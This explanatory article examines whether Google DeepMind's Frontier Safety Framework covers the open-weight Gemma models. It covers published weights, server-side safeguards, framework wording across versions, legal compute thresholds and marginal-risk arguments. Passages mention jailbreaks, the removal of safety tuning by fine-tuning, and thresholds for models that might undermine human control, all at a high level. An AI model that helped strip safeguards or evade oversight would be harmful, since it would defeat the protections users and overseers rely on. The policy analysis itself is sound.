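# How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats the open-weight Gemma models

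## What is Gemma, and what changes when a model's weights are published?

Gemma is a family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has released since February 2024 for anyone to download, run and alter. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes them as "lightweight" models built from the same technology as Gemini, the company's commercial line. Recent Gemma models accept text and images, and some also accept audio. They respond in text. Google keeps Gemini on its own servers, but it releases Gemma as files that it cannot take back once people have downloaded them.

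The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's written policy for severe risks from its most capable models. It describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyber attack or a biological weapon, and what the company will do when a model has them. Much of the policy assumes that the developer keeps control of the model, so it is hard to apply to Gemma, whose weights are published.

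### Weights, and who holds them

A trained language model is, for most purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After training, the weights are fixed, and what the model can do depends on them. Because the software for running the model is generic and free, anyone who has the weights and a large enough computer can use the model.

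Running a Gemma 4 model does not require a very large computer. The biggest has about 31 billion weights and takes up 64 gigabytes of memory as released, or 19.2 gigabytes in a compressed version, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Compressed versions of the larger models run on consumer graphics cards, according to Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*. When compressed and used only for text, the smallest model needs 0.8 gigabytes and works on a phone with no internet connection. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT fine-tuned Gemma to work primarily in Bulgarian.

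An **open-weight model** is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, under any licence and with or without the training data and code. A **hosted model** is one that users reach only through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor, filter or stop its use.

"Open source" is a narrower and more disputed label. In software it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the source code. Many people hold that an AI model is open source only if outsiders also get what they need to understand how it was built, including at least a proper account of the training data. Gemma 4 has an open-source licence but not such an account. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is approved by the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the standard list of open-source licences. Google's licensing announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), presents this as a first for the family. But the *Gemma 4 Technical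 Report* describes the pre-training data in one sentence, as web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025, which is too little information to rebuild the model. The Gemma Team's own term, "open-weight", is more exact.

A model can be available both on a server and as a download. At launch, Google offered the two larger Gemma 4 models in AI Studio, its web service for developers, and also put the weights on Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama, where people download models. If Google blocks a user from AI Studio, that user can still download the same model, so for safety purposes a model counts as hosted only when the server is the only way to use it.

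### The generations so far

| Generation | Released | Sizes | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Google's own Gemma terms |
| Gemma 2 | Mid-2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Google's own Gemma terms |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Google's own Gemma terms |
| Gemma 3n | Mid-2025 | E2B, E4B | Google's own Gemma terms |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 (12B: 3 June 2026) | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B, 31B | Apache 2.0 |

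"B" stands for billions of weights. Models with more weights typically give better answers, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models*. The "E" stands for "effective". E2B contains about 5 billion weights, of which the Gemma Team counts 2.3 billion as effective. The 26B model is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only part of its network, 3.8 billion weights, at each step.

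The start of the timeline comes from Google's own list, *Gemma releases* (2024). 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as 'world's best single-accelerator model'* (2025) gives May 2024 for Gemma 2, while the encyclopedia article *Gemma (language model)* gives June. The 12B model was a late addition to Gemma 4. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops.

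There was no Gemma 5 by early December 2026. In late November the official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026), still led with Gemma 4. Specialised offshoots have kept appearing, including models for medical images, for translation between 55 languages and for spotting content that breaks a policy. The newest is CellGemma, which Azizi and Barral (2026), in *CellGemma*, announced on 1 December as a tool for predicting how human cells respond to candidate treatments. Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reports that it starts from Gemma 4 E4B and carries the same Apache licence. A user supplies a description of a cell and a treatment, and the model predicts which genes become more or less active. Some Gemma models, such as CellGemma, are not chatbots, so a test of how a chatbot answers rude or dangerous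 questions would reveal little about them.

Gemma downloads have grown fast. In March 2025, 9to5Google reported over 100 million downloads and 60,000 variants, which are altered versions made by other people. By Gemma 4's launch in April 2026, Google counted over 400 million downloads and more than 100,000 variants. On 20 August 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that downloads had passed one billion and still put the number of variants at "over one-hundred thousand". If Google counted the same way each time, more than half of the billion downloads came in the four and a half months after Gemma 4's launch.

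That "if" matters because, as TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* points out, Google has not published its method, named the platforms it counted or broken the total down by model or year. The figure also leaves out the copies of Gemma that Google builds into Android and the Chrome browser, according to a Google engineer. Downloads don't measure the number of users either, since one developer may download the same file many times and one downloaded copy may serve millions of people. Gemma is also not the most popular open-weight family. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models the same week.

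The exact total hardly matters for the question of control, though, because copies of Gemma are on machines all over the world. Farabet and Lacombe write that NASA and two startups also run Gemma on hardware in orbit.

### Safeguards that need a server, and safeguards in the weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and most of the safeguards that developers rely on act on the requests sent to it or the answers sent back. The developer can block dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. It can also monitor use and ban customers, for example one who is collecting the pieces of an attack over many separate conversations. When somebody discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around the model's refusals, the developer can patch the system for every user at once.

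Withdrawal works the same way. In October 2026 Google retired the hosted model Gemini 3.7 Flash. Developers could no longer select it in AI Studio, and Google's servers began passing requests for it to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers had never held a copy of the model, so they did not have to delete anything.

When Gemma runs on someone else's computer, Google does not see the questions or answers, so it cannot filter them, and it has no account to close. It can publish corrected weights, but the holders of the old file decide whether to switch. It can also take down its own download pages, but existing copies and the variants made from them will keep working. People who run a copy can add their own filters and monitoring, and the Gemma Team encourages developers to do so. A company that builds a public app on Gemma has good reasons to follow that advice, but someone who downloaded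 the model to do harm does not.

Two safeguards do go out with the file, because Google applies them before release and their effects are in the numbers themselves.

The first is data filtering, which limits what a model learns. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes filtering the pre-training data to reduce the risk of unsafe output and to remove certain personal and other sensitive information. A second round of filtering removed examples of unsafe or toxic answers from the data for the later stage of training.

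The second is safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The Gemma Team based this tuning on Google's general content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, instructions for dangerous acts, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It then tested the models without outside filters, which is the right condition for an open-weight model because people who download it have no filter unless they install one. The team found "minimal policy violations" at every size but gives no rate.

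Those results describe Gemma as Google released it, but anyone who downloads the weights is free to change the model and can remove its safety tuning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges this possibility and gives it as the main reason for guarding the weights of dangerous models.

Publishing the weights can still be reasonable, because customers want the same privacy that keeps Google from monitoring Gemma. Google advertises that Gemma 4 runs locally and privately, without depending on a cloud service. A hospital that does not let patient records leave the building can use such a model but not a hosted one. However, Google cannot offer this privacy to the hospital while withholding it from everyone else.

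### The Frontier Safety Framework in outline

Google published the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024, three months after Gemma 1. It published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, two weeks after Gemma 4. Google DeepMind lists versions 2.0 and 3.0 in between. The framework applies to "frontier" models, and whether that includes Gemma depends on how Google has worded the scope.

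The framework is based on **critical capability levels** (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research that a model speeds up or automates. Version 3.1 added **tracked capability levels** (TCLs) for CBRN threats and for models that might undermine human control. TCLs are lower thresholds, set for harm that is significant but not severe.

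The cyber domain has one CCL, **cyber uplift level 1**. A model reaches it when it helps attackers with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs **early warning evaluations**, tests of dangerous abilities that show how close the model is to this level. During these tests, Google tries to give the model the tools and computing time that real attackers would probably add.

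An **alert threshold** sits below the CCL. A model that crosses it may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google's experts then judge how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold.

For a model that does reach cyber uplift level 1, Google has two kinds of safeguard. **Security mitigations** protect the weights against theft and tampering. The recommended standard for this CCL is "security level 2+", which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but not the strongest states. **Deployment mitigations** counter misuse of the model. Google's examples are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Of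 these, only safety training is contained in the weights themselves. A bug bounty could still uncover a flaw in a published model, but the fix would not reach the copies people already have.

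## Does the Frontier Safety Framework cover Gemma?

The framework requires Google to test Gemma for dangerous abilities only if Gemma counts as a "frontier" model. None of the framework's four versions mentions Gemma, but this proves little because none mentions Gemini either. The answer depends on the framework's general wording, which Google has changed with each new version, and on what Google has written about Gemma elsewhere. On that evidence, Google probably does not count Gemma as a frontier model and has not promised it a full assessment. However, Google claims it followed the framework when it tested Gemma 4.

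### The wording in four versions

| Version | Models Google undertakes to test | Main Gemma releases while it was in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | "frontier models", periodically | Gemma 2 |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | "our most powerful frontier models", regularly | Gemma 3, Gemma 3n |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | each "new frontier AI model", at its first outside release | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B (2 April 2026) |
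| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | the same, now with a definition of "frontier" | Gemma 4 12B (3 June 2026) |

Gemma 1 came out before the Frontier Safety Framework existed. Gemma 2 came out soon after the framework's first version, but Google had given itself until early 2025 to implement that version, so it did little to constrain Gemma 2, however "frontier" was defined.

Under version 1.0, Google planned to evaluate its models whenever their "effective compute" had risen sixfold, and again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines a model's size, its training data, improvements in algorithms and raw computing power into one number. Google estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model two to two and a half times as large. Such a schedule follows the largest models. If Google counted from its largest Gemini, a small Gemma would never trigger a round of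 tests, and the text does not provide a separate count for a second model family.

A footnote in the same version matters more for open weights. Google wrote that a model's capabilities include those that come from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software and tools that turn a bare model into a working system. A developer can control who fine-tunes a hosted model, but anyone can fine-tune Gemma, so almost any fine-tuning is foreseeable. Under a strict reading, Google would have to assess the most dangerous variant that somebody could be expected to make, which may be much more capable than the model Google releases.

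Google dropped the footnote in version 2.0 and wrote instead that its evaluators "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". Later versions keep that sentence with small changes. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, and Google listed as future work better estimates of what attackers might get out of a model, including after further training. Still, part of the definition of a capability became something evaluators try to do, which is a real loss for a model that anyone can retrain.

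Version 2.0 also has the narrowest scope of the four. Google "intended" to evaluate its most powerful frontier models, which implies that it had others and made no commitment about them. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the Google DeepMind blog post that introduced this version, gave Gemini 2.0 as its example of a frontier model. Gemma 3 came out five weeks later, and its 27-billion-weight model seems unlikely to be covered by that wording.

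In version 3.0, Google replaced the intention with a statement that it conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model. It would also assess later versions of that model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This was much firmer, but Google did not define "frontier" until 17 April 2026. So when it released the first four Gemma 4 models on 2 April, nobody outside the company could tell from the framework whether Google had been obliged to assess them.

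Under the framework's wording, public weights alone do not exempt a model. Since version 2.0, the framework has included a clause about releasing the weights of a model that has reached a dangerous level, which would be pointless if open models were always exempt.

### What "frontier" means in version 3.1

The glossary that Google added in April 2026 defines frontier models as models that are trained on a large data set, are general, can do a wide range of distinct tasks and have "high-impact capabilities". Their general abilities in reasoning and in acting as agents must also "near or exceed those of other Google models".

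Gemma 4 fairly clearly meets the opening conditions on data, generality and range. Its training data covers more than 140 languages. The comparison with other Google models is harder to assess because the glossary does not specify which ones.

Google must mean its best models, because the phrase taken literally would make almost any new release a frontier model. Gemma 4 31B, for example, is far better than another Google model, Gemma 3 27B. For competitive programming, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives Gemma 4 31B a Codeforces rating of 2150 and Gemma 3 27B a rating of 110. Google DeepMind's public explanation, *Frontier safety*, is more direct: "We call our most powerful foundation models 'frontier models'."

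Google gives no margin, benchmark or date for judging whether a model is "near" the best Gemini, so it decides whether a model six months behind qualifies. A model that was near the best Gemini on release day might fall behind within weeks, or stay near it for longer if Google delayed the next Gemini.

The comparison is also with Google's own frontier, so a model can lead its class elsewhere and still fall short. In June 2026 Gemma 4 31B was the highest-ranked open "dense" model, one that uses all its weights at every step, on Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. Google advertises the three larger Gemma 4 models as "Frontier intelligence". This shows how loosely the company uses the word "frontier" when selling Gemma, but it is not an admission about the framework.

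Under the framework's glossary, two checkpoints count as the same model if their base abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure made under European law, describes Gemma 4 as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. Gemma 4 is therefore not a version of Gemini, and Gemini's assessment does not automatically cover it.

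The European summary describes later members of the family as "based on Gemma 4", but according to the technical report, the team trained the 12B model from scratch with a new design. If so, it is a new model under Google's rule. It is also the only one of the five sizes released after Google defined "frontier". Since it scores below the 31B on nearly every published benchmark, the case for calling it a frontier model is weaker than for the 31B.

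### Screening models that are not on the frontier

In version 3.1, Google also writes that it "may" apply a **material capability change assessment** to models that are not on the frontier, to find out whether they need a full assessment. Google looks at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input it takes and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations.

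Google screens each updated version of a frontier model and runs the full assessment if two conditions hold. The new version must have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better than the last checkpoint that Google fully assessed. Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

It is unclear how to apply this to Gemma because the result depends on which model it is compared with. Gemma 4 31B would easily meet the condition on performance if compared with Gemma 3 27B. It scores 89.2% on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 20.8% for the older model. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests an agent's work at a computer's command line, it scores 36% against 4%. Some of the gap exists because Gemma 4 reasons step by step before it answers and Gemma 3 does not, but the ability is still real. Gemma 4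 31B might show no improvement over the best Gemini model. Google does not specify which comparison it would use for a model outside the frontier.

Comparing a new Gemma model with Gemini is reasonable for checking whether Google has built something more dangerous than anything it has already examined. For an open release, comparing it with the last open model is more useful, because that shows what people can now run without monitoring.

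### What Google claims about Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) has one sentence on the framework. After reporting few violations of Google's content policies, the Gemma Team describes its approach as "targeted safety testing, upholding the commitments laid out in our Frontier Safety Framework". The report does not mention a CCL, an alert threshold or an early warning evaluation, and it does not specify a version of the framework.

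The reference for that sentence is the May 2024 blog post that introduced version 1.0. In it, Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework exploratory and described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". By July 2026 Google had revised the framework three times. The old citation may just be habit, since researchers often cite the first announcement of something when they mean its current form. But the versions commit Google to different things, so a reader who wants to check the claim cannot tell which version's requirements to use. Version 1.0 would have required the team to take foreseeable fine-tuning into account. Version 3.1 would have required it to consider the lower CBRN threshold, the TCL. Version 3.0, which applied to four of the five models, has neither provision in those terms.

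Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, is even less informative and does not mention the framework. Its safety section covers the content policies and repeats the technical report's claim that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini.

Google's cards for Gemini give reason to doubt that claim, because even smaller Gemini models get at least a paragraph on frontier safety, while the Gemma 4 card has no such section. Gemini 3 Pro has a separate report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, which covers CBRN, cyber attacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory treatment of misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* states, under the heading "Frontier Safety Assessment", that Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, that Flash is less capable, and that Google can therefore rely on Pro's results. Google DeepMind's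 *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* has a section with the same heading, which refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Outside, screened or covered by choice

There are three ways to fit these documents together.

*Gemma is outside the framework by definition.* This is the natural reading of "our most powerful foundation models", and it matches how Google classifies its models. The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini as "our most intelligent AI models" and puts Gemma in a separate group of "lightweight" open models. In July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model listed under safety reports on Google's frontier safety page.

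The small Gemini models don't fit this reading well, though. Flash-Lite is not Google's most powerful model, but it still has a frontier safety section. Google could reply that the assessment of the strongest Gemini 3 model also covers Flash-Lite because they belong to the same series. That is a fair distinction, but the risk depends on what a model can do, not on which series it belongs to. If a weak hosted model deserves a paragraph explaining why it is safe, a weak open model deserves one at least as much, because Google cannot withdraw the open model later.

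The framework could cover Gemma through screening. Version 3.1 permits this but does not require it, and although screening would be sensible, Google has published no evidence that it screened any Gemma model this way. The screening provision appeared after the release of most of the family (E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B), but it could have applied to the 12B in June and to later offshoots such as CellGemma in December 2026. Google has not promised to publish screening results, so it may have screened all of them without outsiders knowing.

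Google's own statements best fit the reading that it covers Gemma by choice. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google says the framework's approaches and mitigations are "not exclusive to models where we believe a severe risk could arise". In the technical report, Google claims to have upheld the framework's commitments for Gemma, which the definition probably leaves out.

The claim is weak because it could be true even if Google never assessed Gemma 4. If the framework required no assessment, releasing the model without one would uphold every commitment. Google may also have run a full set of early warning evaluations and not written them up, which is plausible because it has published some tests of dangerous abilities for earlier generations.

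The most likely of the three possibilities is still that Google covers Gemma by choice, though this coverage is weaker than Gemini's. Google says it followed the framework, and there is no reason to think it ignored severe risks. But outsiders have no requirement to hold it to, so if Google tested the next Gemma less thoroughly, or not at all, it would be hard to show that it had broken a rule.

Google could remove most of the doubt with a paragraph like the one for Gemini 3 Flash. The paragraph would name the assessed Gemini model, state that Gemma is less capable and explain why the result carries over. The explanation is harder for an open model, because Google would have to argue that the capability gap is wide enough to remain after outsiders fine-tune Gemma. The footnote in version 1.0 was meant to capture this point. For the 12B model, Google would also need a newer assessment, because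 Gemini 3 Pro's results were reported against version 3 and so predate the TCLs.

### How the law draws the line

Legislators have tried to define advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", a phrase Google also uses in its glossary, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk and requires its developer to evaluate it and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations.

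These laws matter here because the framework also seems to serve as Google's document for complying with them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks for the European and Californian rules, but that Google DeepMind does not appear to have done so. If Gemma fell under either law, Google would have a strong reason to make sure the framework clearly covered it.

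A rough estimate is possible for Gemma 3 27B. The usual rule multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads in training) and then by six. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. If Google trained the model on 14 trillion tokens, the sum is:

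6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little under a quarter of the European threshold and about 2% of the Californian one.

Gemma 4 31B's training compute is uncertain because Google has not published the number of training tokens. With 30.7 billion weights, the model would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 54 trillion tokens, almost four times the figure for Gemma 3. The European disclosure form does not settle the question, since its highest band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Google does say that it used 10,240 of its v6e chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate, those chips would need about a month to reach the threshold, but Google has not said how long it ran them. The model is probably below the European threshold, but the published facts do not prove it. Reaching California's threshold would take more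 than 500 trillion tokens, so the model is safely below that one.

Gemma learns from other models as well as from raw data. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the predictions of a larger "teacher". According to Google's summary, the Gemini 3 family generated some of Gemma 4's training data. The estimate above covers only the student.

Whether the teacher's computation counts depends on which part of it one means. The preamble to the EU Act includes computation used for "synthetic data generation", along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Running a teacher to produce text for training the student therefore counts, and running it to produce predictions very probably does too. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a teacher that used 276 billion weights per token, on all 14 trillion tokens, would be enough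 to bring Gemma 3 27B's total to 10²⁵. Google has not published the teacher's size.

Under the European rules, Gemini's original training probably does not count towards Gemma's total, because the preamble does not list the training of a teacher model and Google built Gemini as a product in its own right. California counts the original training run and any later changes that a developer makes to an existing foundation model. A student with its own new weights is not a changed version of its teacher, so Gemini's training falls outside that total too.

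A small model can therefore inherit much of what a large one learned, while most of the computation is counted toward the large model. Training methods are also improving. According to the Gemma Team, Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the weights, so small models that stay below a threshold set at a fixed number of operations can be more capable each year.

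## How has Google argued that each Gemma release is safe?

Near the end of the technical report for each generation of Gemma, Google explains why it is acceptable to publish weights that it cannot take back. For the first three generations, Google argued mainly that other developers had already released larger models, so Gemma would add almost nothing to the overall risk. The Gemma 4 report leaves this argument out.

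### What Google claimed each time

In its report on the first Gemma models, Google DeepMind conceded that publishing weights creates two problems that a hosted model does not have. Google could not stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, even though its terms of use forbade this, and it could not filter toxic, false or private material out of the model's answers. It therefore relied on filtering the training data, running safety benchmarks and having its own staff try to make the model misbehave. These measures mostly address accidental harm, and Google acknowledged that it needed stronger defences against deliberate misuse.

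The case for release therefore depended on what other AI systems people could already use. The team expected Gemma to have a "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given "the capabilities of larger systems accessible within the existing ecosystem". It also called the release irreversible and admitted that nobody had yet defined the harms of open models well. As models improved, Google might try longer testing, staggered releases or other ways of giving access.

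Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) makes nearly the same argument, but compares Gemma with "larger and more powerful open models" rather than "accessible" systems, which could include hosted ones. This is a better comparison because a strong hosted model does not let everyone use the same abilities unsupervised. Google also said it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma.

The same report presents Gemma 2 as a new state of the art for open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, the ranking now called Arena. This claim is in tension with the argument that Gemma is safe because other models are ahead. In the report's ranking, four open models scored above Gemma 2 27B, one by only two points.

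With Gemma 3, in March 2025, Google repeated both the "negligible effect" claim and the statement about malicious use, but it dropped the word "more" and now referred to "larger powerful open models". The new wording was easier to defend because voters preferred Gemma 3 to most of its larger rivals. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) reported that the model beat Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 in early Arena votes. On their chart, DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model with a higher score.

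Farabet and Warkentin's second argument compares Gemma with Google's own models. They argued that Google can often test a less capable model less, because it learns enough about that model from thorough tests of a more capable one. They made an exception for Gemma 3, whose better performance in science and mathematics led Google to test whether it could help people make harmful substances. Google judged the risk low.

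The table shows which claims Google made for each generation.

| Claim | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release is irreversible | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| It has a negligible effect on overall risk | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Google knows of no malicious use | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | Stated | Stated, as a "net positive impact" | Stated, with "significantly" | Stated, with "significantly" |

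According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google shares its models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". Google had written almost the same sentence for Gemma 3, so it did not add a new argument to replace the one it removed.

The remaining claim, that the benefits outweigh the risks, is weaker than the claim that a release has a negligible effect on risk, because it allows the added risk to be large if the benefits are larger. Google does not estimate the benefits or the risks. It also has not explained why it dropped the negligible-effect claim, and the omission may be only an edit. Google could still have pointed to stronger open models, since there were more of them in 2026 than in 2025.

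In public, Google has mostly argued that safety measures should be proportionate to risk. The Gemma 1 team called open-sourcing "a responsible practice in most circumstances" and urged people to move beyond debates about "open vs. closed". Farabet and Warkentin asked the industry to develop "risk-proportionate approaches to safety". Applying that principle requires a way to measure risk.

### The argument in steps

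Researchers call the kind of comparison Google made an assessment of **marginal risk**: the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible with other models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the idea its standard form for open models. To assess a release, they recommend six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
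2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and found six incomplete. They also analyzed two threats themselves, and judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person and run it on a laptop.

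Google's single verdict on the "overall risk landscape" is too general, since the answer depends so much on the threat. The Gemma 1 and 2 reports mention deepfake images, which Gemma does not produce, as well as disinformation and illegal or disturbing material. They do not describe who would use Gemma for these purposes, how, or what would stop them. Google published tests of some dangerous abilities, which belong to the fourth step, but did not connect them to a comparison with other open models.

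The answer also goes out of date. When Kapoor and colleagues gave a low estimate for security flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. AISI regards the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

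Written out in full, Google's argument for Gemma 2 and 3 would go roughly like this:

- People can already download models that are at least as useful for causing harm as Gemma.
- Someone who wanted to misuse Gemma could use one of those models instead, at about the same cost.
- Withholding Gemma would therefore prevent very little harm.
- Publishing it has real benefits for research, business and privacy.
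- So Google is justified in publishing it.

Google supported its claim about existing models by citing their size and power, which are only rough guides to how much harm a model could do. It did not defend the claim that a wrongdoer could switch to one of those models about as easily, and without that claim, the existence of stronger models is little evidence that releasing Gemma is safe.

### A baseline that rises with every release

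Any developer can make this argument by pointing to other developers' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, refer to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They note that this reasoning would look strange in other industries. For example, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

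Whether the argument is dangerous depends on the baseline, which is what a developer compares its new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Google's argument uses a post-AI baseline, which can make every model look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

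For example, suppose three developers each release a model, and each release independently has an 80% chance of leading to a disaster. (The numbers come from a reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong.) The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer holds back, the chance is still 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can truthfully claim that its own release adds only about three percentage points to the risk, but if all three release their models for that reason, a disaster is almost certain.

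If each release may be slightly riskier than the last, risk can also build up without limit, even though no single increase looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging open-weight releases against earlier ones, and calls the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Williams and colleagues also point out that someone might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

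Google can reasonably reply that releasing a model weaker than existing open models does not raise the baseline. Such a model gives wrongdoers few new abilities, and the next developer cannot use it to justify releasing something stronger. This argument works for Gemma when the comparison covers all open models, but not when it covers only those small enough to run on a single graphics card. Gemma has often led that group, so the developer of the next small model can point to it to justify a stronger release.

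Ignoring marginal risk altogether would also be a mistake. A model that only repeats what is already on Wikipedia doesn't make anyone more dangerous, so a rule that restricted it would block useful releases without reducing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends assessing how much AI increases existing risks, such as cyber attacks, but measuring the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

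Using both measures is probably best. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls for companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk first and then compare marginal risk with it. A developer could still argue that its model adds little risk, but that argument would no longer be enough once total risk reached the limit. Google's critical capability levels could form part of that limit. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3.0 of the framework also lets Google take competitors into account.

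### Has anyone misused Gemma?

As of December 2026, there seem to be no well-documented public cases of a serious crime or attack carried out with Gemma. This is mildly reassuring, but Google would probably not hear about most misuse, because it does not see how people use their copies.

For Gemma 2, Google described three ways of learning about misuse: working with researchers and developers, doing its own monitoring, and taking reports by email. Criminals will not report their own misuse, and victims may not know that a language model was involved, let alone which one, because text from Gemma does not reliably carry a mark of its origin.

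Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that serious misuse has happened and that it has not, and thinks Google would hear of it one time in ten. If Google then reports hearing nothing, the estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a catastrophe, because people would notice and investigate one. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced open-weight models, warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Most past experience is also with weaker models, and Google first reported no malicious use when Gemma 1 was only a few months old.

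In the Gemma 4 report, Google commits to "monitoring downstream model usage" but gives no findings. Readers cannot tell whether Google has received reports of misuse since March 2025 or has stopped including the statement. Google could clarify this in one sentence. It could also publish what it learns from the modified versions of Gemma that people share openly, which it can inspect without seeing anyone's private use.

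### Chinese open models, and who can run them

The strongest support for Google's old argument now comes from Chinese open models. In the June 2026 Arena ranking in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, seven entries from four Chinese developers rank above Gemma 4 31B among open models, all of them versions of GLM, MiMo, Kimi or DeepSeek. GLM 5.1 leads Gemma by 24 points, which means that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. The lead is narrow, and Arena measures which answers people like, not which model is more dangerous. Still, these models would remain available even if Google withheld Gemma.

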